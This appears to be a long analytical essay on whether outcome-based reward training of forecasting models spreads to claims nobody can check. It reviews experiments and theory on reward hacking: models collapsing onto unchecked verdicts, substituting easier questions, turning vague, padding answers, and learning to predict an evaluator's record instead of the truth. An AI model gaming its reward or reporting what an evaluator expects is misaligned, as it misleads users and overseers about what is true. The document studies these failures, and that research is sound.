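As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of this drift. In such a test, researchers would train a model on outcomes, let it choose its claims, and count how many of the claims it makes before and after training resolve. The closest experiments are on computer programs, refusals and factual essays.

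Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models under a reward much like the two-option one. In one task, a model reads a short Python program and calls it buggy or correct. A "buggy" verdict must include an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm. Tests can't prove a program correct, so the researchers gave every "correct" verdict a fixed reward, even when it was false. Their formula for the push on each program has the same form as the one above, with the probability of a "buggy" verdict in place of *p*.

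On a buggy program, the model is rewarded for the honest verdict only if it finds an input that confirms the bug. One code model did this in 73.5% of its attempts before the training, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be about 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct" for the two verdicts to have the same expected reward. The researchers tested this break-even point with two code models, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict on 20% or fewer of the relevant problems. No run that started above the break-even point collapsed.

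Most runs that started below the break-even point collapsed, but some that started just under it recovered, because the model got better at the checkable task and its average reward rose. To confirm this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, at the model's original success rate. On one set of logic puzzles, with runs starting at 95% of break-even, all four models with the real checker recovered and all four with the lottery collapsed. So a developer can't measure *r* once at the start and assume the direction of drift will stay the same.

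Setting the reward for the measurable verdict too high also did harm. When it was three times the break-even level, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The tendency to answer "buggy" had spread from programs with bugs to correct ones. This matters even for a developer who trains only on fixed questions, because training on one kind of prompt can change a model's answers to another.

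These results support the arithmetic of the two-option model. They are weaker evidence about drift, because both verdicts answer the question the researchers asked. The researchers could also recognise a bluff because they knew which programs were buggy, whereas nobody has an answer key for the shop.

The reward for not answering can greatly change how often a model declines to answer and how often it is wrong. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of Llama 3.1 on factual questions. On one benchmark, without access to a search engine, the model declined about 15% of the questions before training. Training with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know", eliminated refusals. When "I don't know" earned 0 instead, the model declined about 45% of the questions. Compared with before training, its wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%,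 and its right answers fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%. Under this second set of rewards, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

A model rewarded for declining short questions can also start refusing questions that need long answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a reward of 0.1 for declining a short question and 0 for a wrong answer. One of their models then refused about 30% of the questions in a test of long factual answers. In another of their models, wrong answers dropped quickly during the first 40 training steps while accuracy rose noticeably only later, so the model apparently learned to be cautious faster than it learned to be right.

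For long answers, Wang and colleagues gave the main part of the reward only if every claim checked out. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing, an answer with 5 claims passes 59% of the time, and one with 17 claims passes 17% of the time. In the long-answer test, the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 5.2 for one version of the model that refused so often. They had included a penalty for thin answers, but it was too weak to prevent the drop.

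The best evidence that a reward can change what a model writes about comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They used VeriScore, a program that extracts the verifiable claims from an answer and checks them against a web search. In one of their early runs, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is scored well with an answer that called him an immigration attorney, said details about his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

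Their comparison of rewards shows the same thing on a larger scale. The win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward | Claims supported by the search | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share supported, plus a bonus for more supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
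| Share supported, plus a bonus for beating the untrained model's answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The bonus for more supported claims improved both factual measures but made the answers worse. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. They fixed most of this by also rewarding overall quality and relevance, as scored by an AI judge.

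*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a later replication that used a reward of the same basic form but a smaller budget. The replication did not reproduce the joint gain in precision and detail, and a judge preferred the retrained model's answers to the original model's in only about a third of cases. The smaller budget may explain the difference.

All of these long-answer experiments used claims about existing facts, and nobody counted the models' unresolvable claims before and after training. The Wildes answer is a clear case of question substitution, which means answering an easier question than the one asked. It doesn't show that outcome training would produce the same habit, or how often it would appear.

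### Teachers, tournaments and proxies

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a version of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, in which workers have several duties and an employer can measure only some of them. Their main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes argued that teachers would give up on curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills to drill what the tests cover.

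In the formal model, how burdensome a worker finds the job depends on their total effort across all duties. Paying more for one duty therefore draws effort away from the rest, and the case for paying by results gets weaker as the other duties get harder to measure. The best contract can be a fixed wage, even when one duty can be measured well and the worker would respond strongly to being paid for it. This might explain why a newspaper pays a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary.

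Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. An AI developer could similarly train one model on outcomes to forecast fixed questions. A separate model, trained by other means, would decide which questions a report needs to address, so that the forecaster does not choose the subject.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the argument to AI reward design. In its example, a robot's designer thinks of fetching coffee as one task, but the robot must also avoid harming the people in the break room. A strong reward for fetching coffee can make the robot worse at avoiding harm, which nobody measures.

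Wang and Huang (2026) make the assumptions behind this explicit in a proof in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They treat an AI model as dividing a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output, only some of which the evaluation covers. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluation covers one, and the model's behaviour reflects the evaluation and the developer's real aims in equal parts. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the model puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality and 20% into the other, although an even split would be best.

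That result assumes that effort on one quality does not improve another. This is often reasonable for a worker with limited hours. Whether it holds for a model is a large part of what we want to find out, because practice at forecasting traffic changes the same network that answers questions about shops. The model may learn to weigh evidence better in general, and its unmeasured answers would then improve without any reward. The comparison with workers holds up better within a single report, where space and computing power are limited and a paragraph on traffic displaces one on the shop.

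Models differ from teachers in two other ways. A teacher has to know what the test covers to teach to it, but a model can drift without representing the reward at all, because training makes high-scoring answers more common. A fixed wage leaves a conscientious teacher free to teach well, but a model that gets the same reward for everything receives no updates, so it gets neither better nor worse.

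Human forecasting tournaments face this problem when organisers choose the questions. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, explained that tournament questions must be "rigorously resolvable, which means they have to be micro", while the debates people care about concern large questions. Like Metaculus, he recommended asking several small questions about each large one. The organisers choose these questions, so a forecaster can't switch to other ones. But a model that breaks a large question into small ones both chooses the questions and forecasts the answers, and a reward based on its forecasts will influence both.

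Tetlock also described how experts answer questions when nobody can check their answers. In the early 1990s he asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Their answers matched their politics so closely that the question could have been used in a test of ideology. Liberals and conservatives agreed that Reagan was nearly assassinated in 1981 and disagreed only about what would have happened without him.

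In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano extended the worry to whole societies. Trial and error works for any goal that is easy to measure over a short time, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but not for helping Bob decide whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal, because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for the measurable kind. In the comments on the original post, Carl Shulman objected that people with reasonably well-behaved AI would use it to notice and largely reverse such trends.

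Shulman's reply seems right for the drift described here, provided that someone checks for it. Changing *b* takes one line of code, but the training reward won't reveal the problem, because it goes up as the model drops the claims that earn less.

### Five things a trained model might do

Suppose a user asks a model, before outcome training, whether the charge caused the furniture shop to close. The model says there is about a 40% chance, because a third of the shop's customers came by car. Training could change this answer in several ways.

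| Behaviour | A reply after training | Sign by which to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated judgment carries over | "About 25%. Two similar shops outside the zone closed the same spring." | The probability moves by a sensible amount when the relevant evidence changes, more reliably than before |
| Answers stay as they were | "About 40%. A third of its customers came by car." | Differences from the old answers are no larger than those between repeated answers from the old model |
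| A measurable question replaces the one asked | "There is a 70% chance that at least five shops in the zone will close in 2028." | The answer contains a different kind of claim from the question and never returns to the shop |
| Answers turn vague or abstain | "Many factors affect local retail." | The old model committed itself and the new one doesn't, with the same evidence |
| Answers are bent where no one can check | "Yes, the charge clearly closed it." | The answer follows something irrelevant to the truth, such as the user's politics, while answers to similar checkable questions don't |

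The two-option model suggests that rewards that are positive for forecasts and zero for everything else favour substitution, while penalty-style rewards with zero for everything else favour vagueness. Any reward that lets a model avoid a bad score by being unclear also favours vagueness. OpenForecaster's "Unknown" answers arose in a related way, although all its questions had answers. If the developer leaves unresolvable claims out of the average or trains only on fixed questions, the model has no direct incentive to change how it answers questions that cannot be scored. Any change would have to spread from the scored questions, and could make those answers better or worse.

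Some good answers look like substitution at first. A careful analyst would want to know how many other shops closed, and could reasonably forecast that number before forming a view about Station Road. It is substitution if the model gives only that forecast and no view about Station Road. Similarly, a reply of "somewhere between 20% and 60%" may be the best reading of poor evidence, so a wide range is a sign of vagueness only if the old model could justify a narrower one.

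Bent answers are the hardest to catch, because they can be specific, confident and on topic. A model that gives them hasn't necessarily lost the ability to judge. In one set of logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple statistical readout to a model's internal activity before training. After the model had collapsed into giving the unchecked verdict, the same readout could still be used to identify the true one.

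## Judging whether observed outcomes can settle answers about unobserved facts

Outcome training can't establish the correct answers about the furniture shop. Two models that give the same answers to every claim that resolves earn the same reward, even if they disagree about every claim that never resolves. This is true for any scoring rule and any number of training questions.

### Reporting the truth and predicting the record

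In outcome training, a gap between the true answer and what a named source reports can affect which model the developer gets. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 questions about whether traffic into the zone passed some threshold, and takes the answers from the transport authority's published counts. The authority's cameras miss many cars in heavy snow, so for 20 of the questions the published count is below the threshold although the true number was above it.

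Suppose two models can both predict the traffic and how snow affects the cameras. The truth model reports whether traffic exceeded the threshold, while the record model reports whether the published count will exceed it.

| | Truth model | Record model |
|---|---|---|
| 980 questions with a correct count | Right | Right |
| 20 questions with a snow error | Scored as wrong | Scored as right |
| Average Brier reward at full confidence | −0.02 | 0 |
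| "Did the charge close the shop?" | Its best estimate of the cause | Nothing in training determines this |

Training favours the record model. The gap of 0.02 is small, but it persists, and in the previous section's two-option illustration it would raise the share of record-predicting answers from 50% to 90% in about 660 steps.

The pressure depends on the errors being predictable. If the authority got a random 2% of the answers wrong, no model could predict which ones. The best response would be to lower every confidence from 100% to 98%, which improves the expected reward only from −0.0200 to −0.0196. The model would then be slightly underconfident about traffic, which most developers could accept.

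Correcting the labels helps only partly. If the developer compares the counts with payment records and fixes the 20 errors, the truth model gets 1,000 right and the record model gets 980, but a model that predicts the payment records also gets 1,000. If the authority had made no errors, the truth model and the record model would have tied from the start.

When a user asks about the shop, the record model has no record to predict. It might answer with what an official inquiry would conclude or what the local newspaper would print. The answer could be specific and well informed, and a user could easily mistake it for calibrated judgment, the most desirable of the five behaviours described earlier.

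### A theorem about perfect feedback

In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". The task is to train a model to report what it knows, including about facts that its developers can't observe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem and prove that a large class of training methods can't guarantee a solution.

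The paper describes the world as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones affect which. The diagram includes the model's answer and its reward. A variable is observable for someone who has direct access to its value when making a decision, and latent for everyone else. The reward used in training can't depend on variables that are latent for the developers. The paper's running example is a model that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects all these readings, but nobody recorded it, so no reward can directly check an answer about it.

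An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value of the variable. It is honest if it is the value that the model itself considers most likely. In symbols, an answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if, for every other possible value *z*,

Pr(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ Pr(Y = z | what the model observes)

where the probabilities come from the model's own picture of the world. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will occasionally repeat a mistaken call, which is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues show that a sufficiently capable model with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a promising way to get honest ones.

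It fails outright if the evaluator makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, as in the example with 20 snow errors. Matching the evaluator earns the highest reward, so a model that maximises its reward will repeat those mistakes instead of giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability of being true. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an evaluation simulator. The record model counts as one, because the evaluator can be a mechanism as well as a person.

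Their main theorem covers the case without errors. The proof has four steps.

1. Define two goals. One pays for the answer most likely to be true, the other for the answer that the evaluator would give.
2. During training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. Somewhere outside the training conditions the evaluator would be wrong, and there the best answer for one goal earns nothing under the other.
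4. A model that pursues the evaluator's answer everywhere performs perfectly in training. If the training method may return any model that performs perfectly, it may return this one.

If we grant the condition in the fourth step, which Friedl and colleagues call indifference, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem is still useful because it shows that neither perfect labels nor more of them remove the problem, as long as the evaluator would err somewhere outside training.

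Under the theorem, a developer who rewards only answers, with a method that doesn't favour any of the models that answer perfectly over the others, can't be sure of getting an honest one. The theorem doesn't give the probability of getting a simulator, and nobody knows how closely real training matches its condition. Real training starts from a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and it finds some solutions more easily than others, which could favour either the truth model or the record model. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine more than the answers, such as the readout that Bottman and Oblomkov fitted to a model's internal activity. But a developer has to fit such a readout on examples with known answers, where the truth and the record mostly agree.

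The results also assume that developers and model share one list of variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. The result about predictable errors further requires that the answer affect nothing except the reward, and that the best way of answering change when conditions change. The paper does not cover questions about causal structure. So the theorem applies directly to a traffic count that nobody recorded, but it applies to the shop example only if we treat "the charge closed the shop" as another variable.

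The definitions cover single answers, but a model in outcome training usually states a probability, and under a proper scoring rule it does best by stating the probability it actually holds. The problem remains, because the rule encourages honesty about whatever the developer scores. The record model can honestly state the probability that the published count will pass the threshold. Friedl and colleagues add that scoring rules and auctions elicit honest reports by paying for the report in question. A deployed model gets no reward for its answer about the shop, so any honesty in that answer has to carry over from training.

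### LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Yoshua Bengio leads research at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit developing a design called Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true.

Before training, a sorting process labels every piece of text as a fact or a statement. The facts are direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs, and proven results. Everything else is labeled a statement, with its source and date. For example, a page from the Flat Earth Society becomes a true record that the society published those words. The labels for the congestion charge might look like this.

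| Text | Form in the training data |
|---|---|
| Camera 4 registered 2,310 cars on 3 March | Fact |
| 1.9 million cars entered the zone in March | Statement by the transport authority |
| The charge closed my shop | Statement by the owner to a newspaper |
| The charge closed the shop | Latent variable, which the data never state as a fact |

In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, whenever the data contain someone's claim that X, training must include "X is true" as a possible explanation for the claim. A component called the Explainer proposes other explanations, such as the owner's hope for compensation. The Predictor gives each explanation a probability, including "X is true", and training adjusts the probabilities so that together they account for the data. Developers can then ask about X in the factual form, which is meant to elicit a judgment about the world rather than an imitation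 of what an owner or official would write.

This distinction could help with the snow errors. If the data presents the authority's total as the authority's statement, then "fewer than 2 million cars entered" and "the authority reported fewer than 2 million" are separate claims, and snow can explain why they differ. If the data presents the total as a fact, it presents the 20 errors as facts too, and the factual form starts to mean "what the authority records". Even with a raw camera log, the fact is that the camera registered 2,310 cars, and it takes an inference to conclude that 2,310 cars passed it. A developer could use this part of the design in ordinary outcome training by naming the source in questions about the record and keeping separate wording for questions about the world.

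Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a claim after taking the data into account. Bayes' rule gives it as

P(claim | data) = P(data | claim) × P(claim) / P(data)

P(claim) is the prior, the probability before seeing the data. Given the prior and the data, the rule determines a probability for every claim, observable or not. The design requires a training objective that reaches its minimum only when the Predictor gives the posterior for every question it can receive. Under such an objective, two models that disagreed about the shop couldn't both get the best possible score, because at most one would match the posterior.

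Bengio and colleagues call a prediction honest if it depends only on the prior, the data and the class of models considered, and not on any preference about the prediction's effects. Such a prediction can still be wrong.

### What the prior contributes

In a simplified version of the shop case, the only evidence is that the owner blamed the charge. Suppose the owner would do so with probability 0.9 if the charge really closed the shop, and with probability 0.6 if something else did. With a prior of 20%, the posterior is

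0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 27%

With a prior of 50%, the posterior is 60%. If the owner would blame the charge with probability 0.9 whatever the cause, the statement carries no information about the cause, so the posterior equals the prior.

| Prior | Posterior if the statement is some evidence | Posterior if it is no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |

The posterior odds between two explanations are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that each explanation gives to the data. If both predict all the data equally well, that ratio is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value, no matter how much more data of this kind is collected.

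The prior matters less than this example suggests when other cases are relevant. Bengio and colleagues assume that the same mechanisms govern similar events, so evidence about other shops bears on this one. If ten shops in every hundred closed, and three of those ten would have survived without the charge, then a closed shop about which we know nothing else has a 30% chance of being one that would have survived. The shop's accounts might change that figure. But no observation can distinguish between some explanations. Bengio and colleagues mention two causal models, one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and one in which its mass in pounds determines its mass in kilograms, and measuring the two masses cannot show which model is right.

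They propose a broad, neutral prior, such as one that gives more weight to causal models with shorter descriptions. This is a reasonable default in science, but it's unclear why the true cause of one shop's closure should have the shortest description. Two developers with different priors could train Predictors that are equally honest by this definition but answer 20% and 50%, and no later event would show which prior was better. A developer who can estimate answers under several priors should report the spread, because it shows the user how much of the answer comes from the evidence.

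### Whether the two papers conflict

Ward is an author of both papers, and Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. The papers start from different assumptions.

| | Friedl and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | A single best guess | A probability |
| An honest answer | The value the model believes most likely | The posterior, given the prior and data |
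| What training scores | Agreement with an evaluator | Distance from the posterior on every question |
| Models that fit the observations equally well | Training may return any of them | The prior separates them |
| What a sentence refers to | Known to both sides by assumption | Learned from language and data |

The results are compatible. The theorem covers methods that may return any perfectly performing model, while LawZero's objective is supposed to have only one best solution. If developers could build that objective and train a model until it reached the minimum, the method could return only that solution, and the theorem wouldn't apply. But Bengio and colleagues state the objective as a requirement without constructing it. They also specify the sorting of text into facts and statements without giving a finished algorithm for it. Exact posteriors are usually impossible to compute, so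 their claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power.

Their argument is most vulnerable on what sentences mean. A Predictor could treat "the charge closed the shop" as though it meant "an official inquiry would blame the charge", and keep its probabilities consistent under that reading. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden meaning would add complexity, because the sentence has to fit its paraphrases, translations and contradictions as well as relevant measurements. They expect the ordinary meaning to do this most simply. This is fairly convincing for traffic, where many direct measurements help fix what "entered the zone" means, but less convincing for the shop, because every record of the cause is somebody's statement.

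They present the point as an assumption that needs testing, and say that the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said drift in the meaning of latent variables was the part that might prove hard, and that he couldn't completely rule it out. He hoped people could trust the system's confident answers, even though it might not reveal all of its latent knowledge.

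The 2026 paper defines this property precisely. With a tolerance of 0.1, a failure is a question to which the Predictor gives more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or less than 5% when the posterior is above 10%. The paper proves that the share of failures shrinks toward zero as training continues, but the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask. That assumption covers most of what a sceptic would doubt. The property also helps little with the shop. If the posterior is 27%, the Predictor shouldn't be confident either way, but the guarantee doesn't distinguish an answer of 27% from one of 60%.

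Both papers leave out models that can influence the outcomes they are scored on. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. In his talk, Bengio warned against online reinforcement learning on real-world prediction errors for this reason. Chandak and colleagues trained on archived news, which avoids the problem because the events are over. *FutureWorld* scores forecasts of live events, so the danger would arise there if people acted on the forecasts before the events resolved.

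### Testing whether honesty generalises

As of early December 2026, LawZero appears not to have published any experiments on Scientist AI, but Bengio and colleagues suggest some. Researchers could ask about the same claim in the factual form and as somebody's statement, and check whether the answers differ when they should. They could also check whether answers stay the same when the claim is paraphrased or translated, especially for kinds of claim that appear in the data mostly as statements. Finally, they could fine-tune an existing language model on labelled data with the new objective and compare its reasoning and safety with those of ordinary models, which would cost much less than building a Predictor from scratch.

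Christiano had proposed a more general experiment in 2021 to test whether a model trained to answer honestly where people can check its answers stays honest where they can't. For example, trainers could reward correct answers about the literal meaning of a foreign text. For questions about its tone, they would reward only answers that seem plausible and fit the model's other answers. Researchers who know the language would then check whether the answers about tone are right.

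Christiano thought each added plausibility check would eliminate some dishonest ways of answering, until telling the truth might be the easiest remaining way to pass them all. A sceptical commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%, because coherent but often wrong answers would also fit the training. The disagreement over LawZero's design is similar, since that design also relies on consistency to narrow down answers about unobserved facts.

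Later research has produced useful pieces of such a test. Friedl and colleagues cite a benchmark for detecting tampered measurements, models built to have hidden knowledge, and methods that predict a model's beliefs from its internal activity. They still want to see studies of how honesty generalises from easy questions to hard ones.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) gives a reason not to assume that more accurate models will be more honest. It compares models' statements under pressure to lie with their statements when asked neutrally. Across the models tested, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, and no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Those models are now old, and resisting pressure to lie is a different skill from answering honestly when nobody can check.

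Any version of Christiano's experiment needs testers who know the right answers. A positive result would show that honesty extends from questions the trainers can check to questions only the testers can check. Even then, a model that predicts what a well-informed tester would write would pass as easily as one that reports the truth.

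## Testing whether forecasting skill carries over

A developer can adapt Christiano's experiment to outcome training by using questions that resemble the unresolvable ones but have known answers. The developer keeps all questions of that kind out of training, then checks whether training on elections and traffic counts has made the model better at answering them. If it has, the model's answers about the furniture shop may well have improved too. Otherwise, users have no reason to trust those answers more than before.

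### Questions whose answers only the tester knows

| Kind of claim | Stand-in with a known answer | How the stand-in differs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | How many cars would have entered a simulated city without its charge? The tester runs the simulation again without it. | A simulated city is simpler than a real one |
| Causal attribution | Which of two changes broke a computer program? The tester undoes each change in turn. | Few shops close for a reason that someone can undo |
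| Long-term effect | How healthy were the children of one town thirty years later? The tester has unpublished records. | The model knows roughly how those thirty years went |
| Value judgment | None | There is no agreed answer to hold back |

For value judgments, the tester can at least check whether a reply changes with something irrelevant, such as the politics that the user mentions.

Where no suitable records exist, the tester can make up a case with a known answer. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) uses this idea for training. It turns open-ended tasks into a game in which one player is secretly a spy and the players vote on who it is. Because the program assigned the spy, it can score the votes without a judge. A tester could similarly write a case file around a cause chosen in advance, although a model might then do well by guessing how testers write.

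Keeping a kind of question out of training means removing every version of it. If the test uses counterfactuals, the training set can't include questions like "How much difference did the charge make?" under another label, because the model could then improve its score through direct practice.

### Comparing the model before and after training

1. Ask the original model every stand-in question several times, with the relevant evidence in the prompt.
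2. Train one copy on outcomes. Train a second copy for as many steps on the same questions, but reward it only for giving a readable probability.
3. Ask both copies the same stand-in questions, with the same evidence.
4. Ask all three models two sets of control questions: new forecasting questions and ordinary factual ones.
5. Ask all three models some real unresolvable questions, such as the 200 user questions from the audit, and label the claims in their answers.

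The second copy learns the answer format and perhaps some habits of reasoning, so any advantage the first copy has over it probably comes from the outcomes. Shuffling the outcomes among the questions would be a worse control, because a model trained on shuffled outcomes would score best by giving every question the same probability.

The new forecasting questions show whether training improved the model's forecasting. If it didn't, the test can't show whether forecasting skill carries over. The factual questions show whether training changed the model's confidence in general. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on factual benchmarks, and a change like that could also raise scores on the stand-ins even if the model's judgment about causes didn't improve.

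Detecting a small gain takes many questions. Suppose the average Brier score on 400 stand-in questions falls from 0.23 to 0.21, and the change on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the average change is 0.2/√400 = 0.01, so the gain is only twice the standard error. Detecting a gain of 0.01 equally well would take 1,600 questions.

The tester should count a refusal or an off-topic answer as 50%, as Afifi and colleagues did with missing forecasts, and record how often each occurs. To measure vagueness, three people can each read a reply and write down the probability they think it conveys. Close estimates, such as 35%, 40% and 40%, indicate a specific reply, while widely spread ones, such as 10%, 50% and 80%, indicate a vague one. This method works equally well on the real unresolvable questions, for which accuracy can't be measured.

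A trait such as vagueness can spread because it happens to accompany high rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Suppose *s* is an answer's score for the trait and *w* is the factor by which training multiplied that answer's probability. For a trait that can be scored from the prompt and answer alone, the change in its average is

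ΔT = Cov(w, s)

For example, a model might have four equally likely answers, two vague (*s* = 1) and two clear (*s* = 0). If training multiplies the probability of each vague answer by 1.2 and of each clear one by 0.8, the covariance between *s* and the multiplier is 0.1, so the share of vague answers rises from 50% to 60%. The paper's experiments measure how much wrong hints sway a model, depending on how often the hints in its training were right.

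### What a pass shows

Passing the test shows that outcome training improved this model's answers to a kind of question it hadn't practised, at least where answers exist. It doesn't show that the model reports the truth instead of predicting the tester's answer key, or that skill on a stand-in question carries over to the real one. For example, a model might learn to trace faults in programs, where one change is usually to blame, and then look for a single cause on Station Road, even though the shop had been failing for years for several reasons.

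A failure to carry over is easier to interpret than a success, provided the test was large enough and forecasting did improve. If the model can't use its new skill to find the fault in a broken program, where the evidence is complete, it is unlikely to use it to explain why a shop closed.

### Seven ways of not seeking the truth

The broadest test of this sort so far is *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from a fellowship program run by the AI company Anthropic. It defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own built-in beliefs by reasoning. It gives the example of a chatbot in 1543 that was trained on church texts and is asked whether Copernicus is right. If the chatbot believes the Pope and says so, it is honest but not truth-seeking.

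The researchers found "truth" hard to define in a usable way, so they listed seven failures instead.

| Failure | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail | An AI judge that uses debate |
| Bending answers to avoid offending anyone | The same judge |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same judge |
| Confirmation bias | Whether the model's earlier belief predicts how that belief will change |
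| Sycophancy within the reasoning | Whether the model does worse after a user backs a false answer that is easy to argue for |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model predicts an answer from the first model's other answers |
| Claims too vague to be disproved | Whether reading the answer helps another model predict relevant search results |

The debate-based judge was the best of about a dozen designs. After the researchers calibrated it on three labelled examples, its scores correlated at 0.595 with human ratings on a set of hard conceptual questions. They compare this with the correlation between two panels of reviewers at a 2021 AI conference, which they give as 5.8. That value is impossible and presumably means 0.58. So the judge may agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. But picking the best of about a dozen designs tends to overstate how good it is,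 and the researchers don't know whether the agreement would hold if they trained a model to get high scores from the judge.

In the sycophancy test, the user gave no reasons for backing the false answer. The models still did worse and were less likely to mention opposing arguments that were stronger but harder to think of.

The consistency measure agreed surprisingly well with LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. The best judges were models trained only to predict text, and these improved with size, while judges further trained to follow instructions got worse with size. But votes measure what people like, so agreement with LMArena is weak evidence that a consistent answer is true.

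The vagueness measure failed. Different predictor models disagreed about which answers were useful, and the scores did not correlate with LMArena rankings. The researchers suspect that accidental word associations hid the signal. Vagueness is one of the main things to watch for when studying drift, and for now it is safer to have human readers measure it.

### Training on one measure and testing on another

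The researchers trained models on some of these measures and tested them on the others. In about half of the tests on measures a model wasn't trained on, training didn't help or made the model worse. Training on one measure significantly improved another in only two cases: training for consistency reduced confusion on conceptual questions, and training for accuracy made the model's beliefs more consistent on forecasting questions. In both cases, the training and test measures came from the same subject area.

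Training on the Brier score improved forecasting more than either supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example answers) or putting examples in the prompt. It made the model better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Supervised fine-tuning made calibration worse, and helped overall only because the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones improved by slightly more than its calibration declined.

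This seems to contradict the study's statement about the grid that no training set-up improved accuracy on forecasting questions. The most likely explanation is that the statement covers only tests of transfer, where the training target and the test differ. If so, only practice at forecasting improved forecasting. The study doesn't state this, and its two accounts of transfer don't fully match either. The discussion of Brier training reports that the model bent its answers less to avoid offence, but the list of significant transfers omits this gain.

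That gain is the most encouraging result for someone who wants better answers about the shop, because a model that stops changing its answers to please people might also stop blaming the charge just because the user dislikes it. But the result depends on the AI judge.

The researchers also compared forecasting with academic review (judging research papers) and found zero correlation between accuracy on the two. Each data point was a system prompt, a model's standing instructions, with results averaged over about ten models. This is weaker evidence against transfer than it sounds, because nobody trained a model for this comparison. It shows only that instructions that help with forecasting don't reliably help with reviewing. The instructions also changed forecasting accuracy very little. Average Brier scores ranged from 0.215 to 0.235 across prompts, compared with 0.20 to 0.27 across models,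 and noise could hide a modest correlation in so narrow a range.

### Rewarding coverage, and why the two rewards didn't combine

For questions without answers, the researchers tried a reward based on human writing of mixed quality. They listed the considerations in a human's response and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned. If the human raised eight points and the model mentions six of them, the reward is 0.75, whatever conclusion the model reaches. Additional points that the human missed don't lower the reward.

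The training questions came from an online debating forum, old books and highly cited recent papers. The trained model improved greatly on other subjects and other measures, mostly because it learned to make use of much longer reasoning. It also began to organise its answers as forecasting reports with explicit probabilities, although it was not rewarded for doing so. The researchers thought it had become better at brainstorming but saw no obvious improvement in its judgment. This may be because mentioning a weak argument never lowered the reward.

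Coverage training followed by Brier training worked poorly, which surprised the researchers. The two look complementary, since Brier training rewards the opposite skill, reducing the considerations to one number. The researchers don't identify a cause, and they describe the whole study as preliminary. They recommend choosing one or the other according to the model's intended use. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* introduces their open-source code, which others can use to check whether a different order or a mixture works better.

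### A test that needs no answers

The measure of confirmation bias can be applied to the shop directly, because it doesn't need to know why the shop closed. It relies on a property of rational belief: if forecasters could predict that new evidence would raise their probability from 60% to 70% on average, they should already be at 70%. In symbols, if *p* is the present belief and *p′* the belief after further evidence or reasoning,

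E[p′ − p | p] = 0

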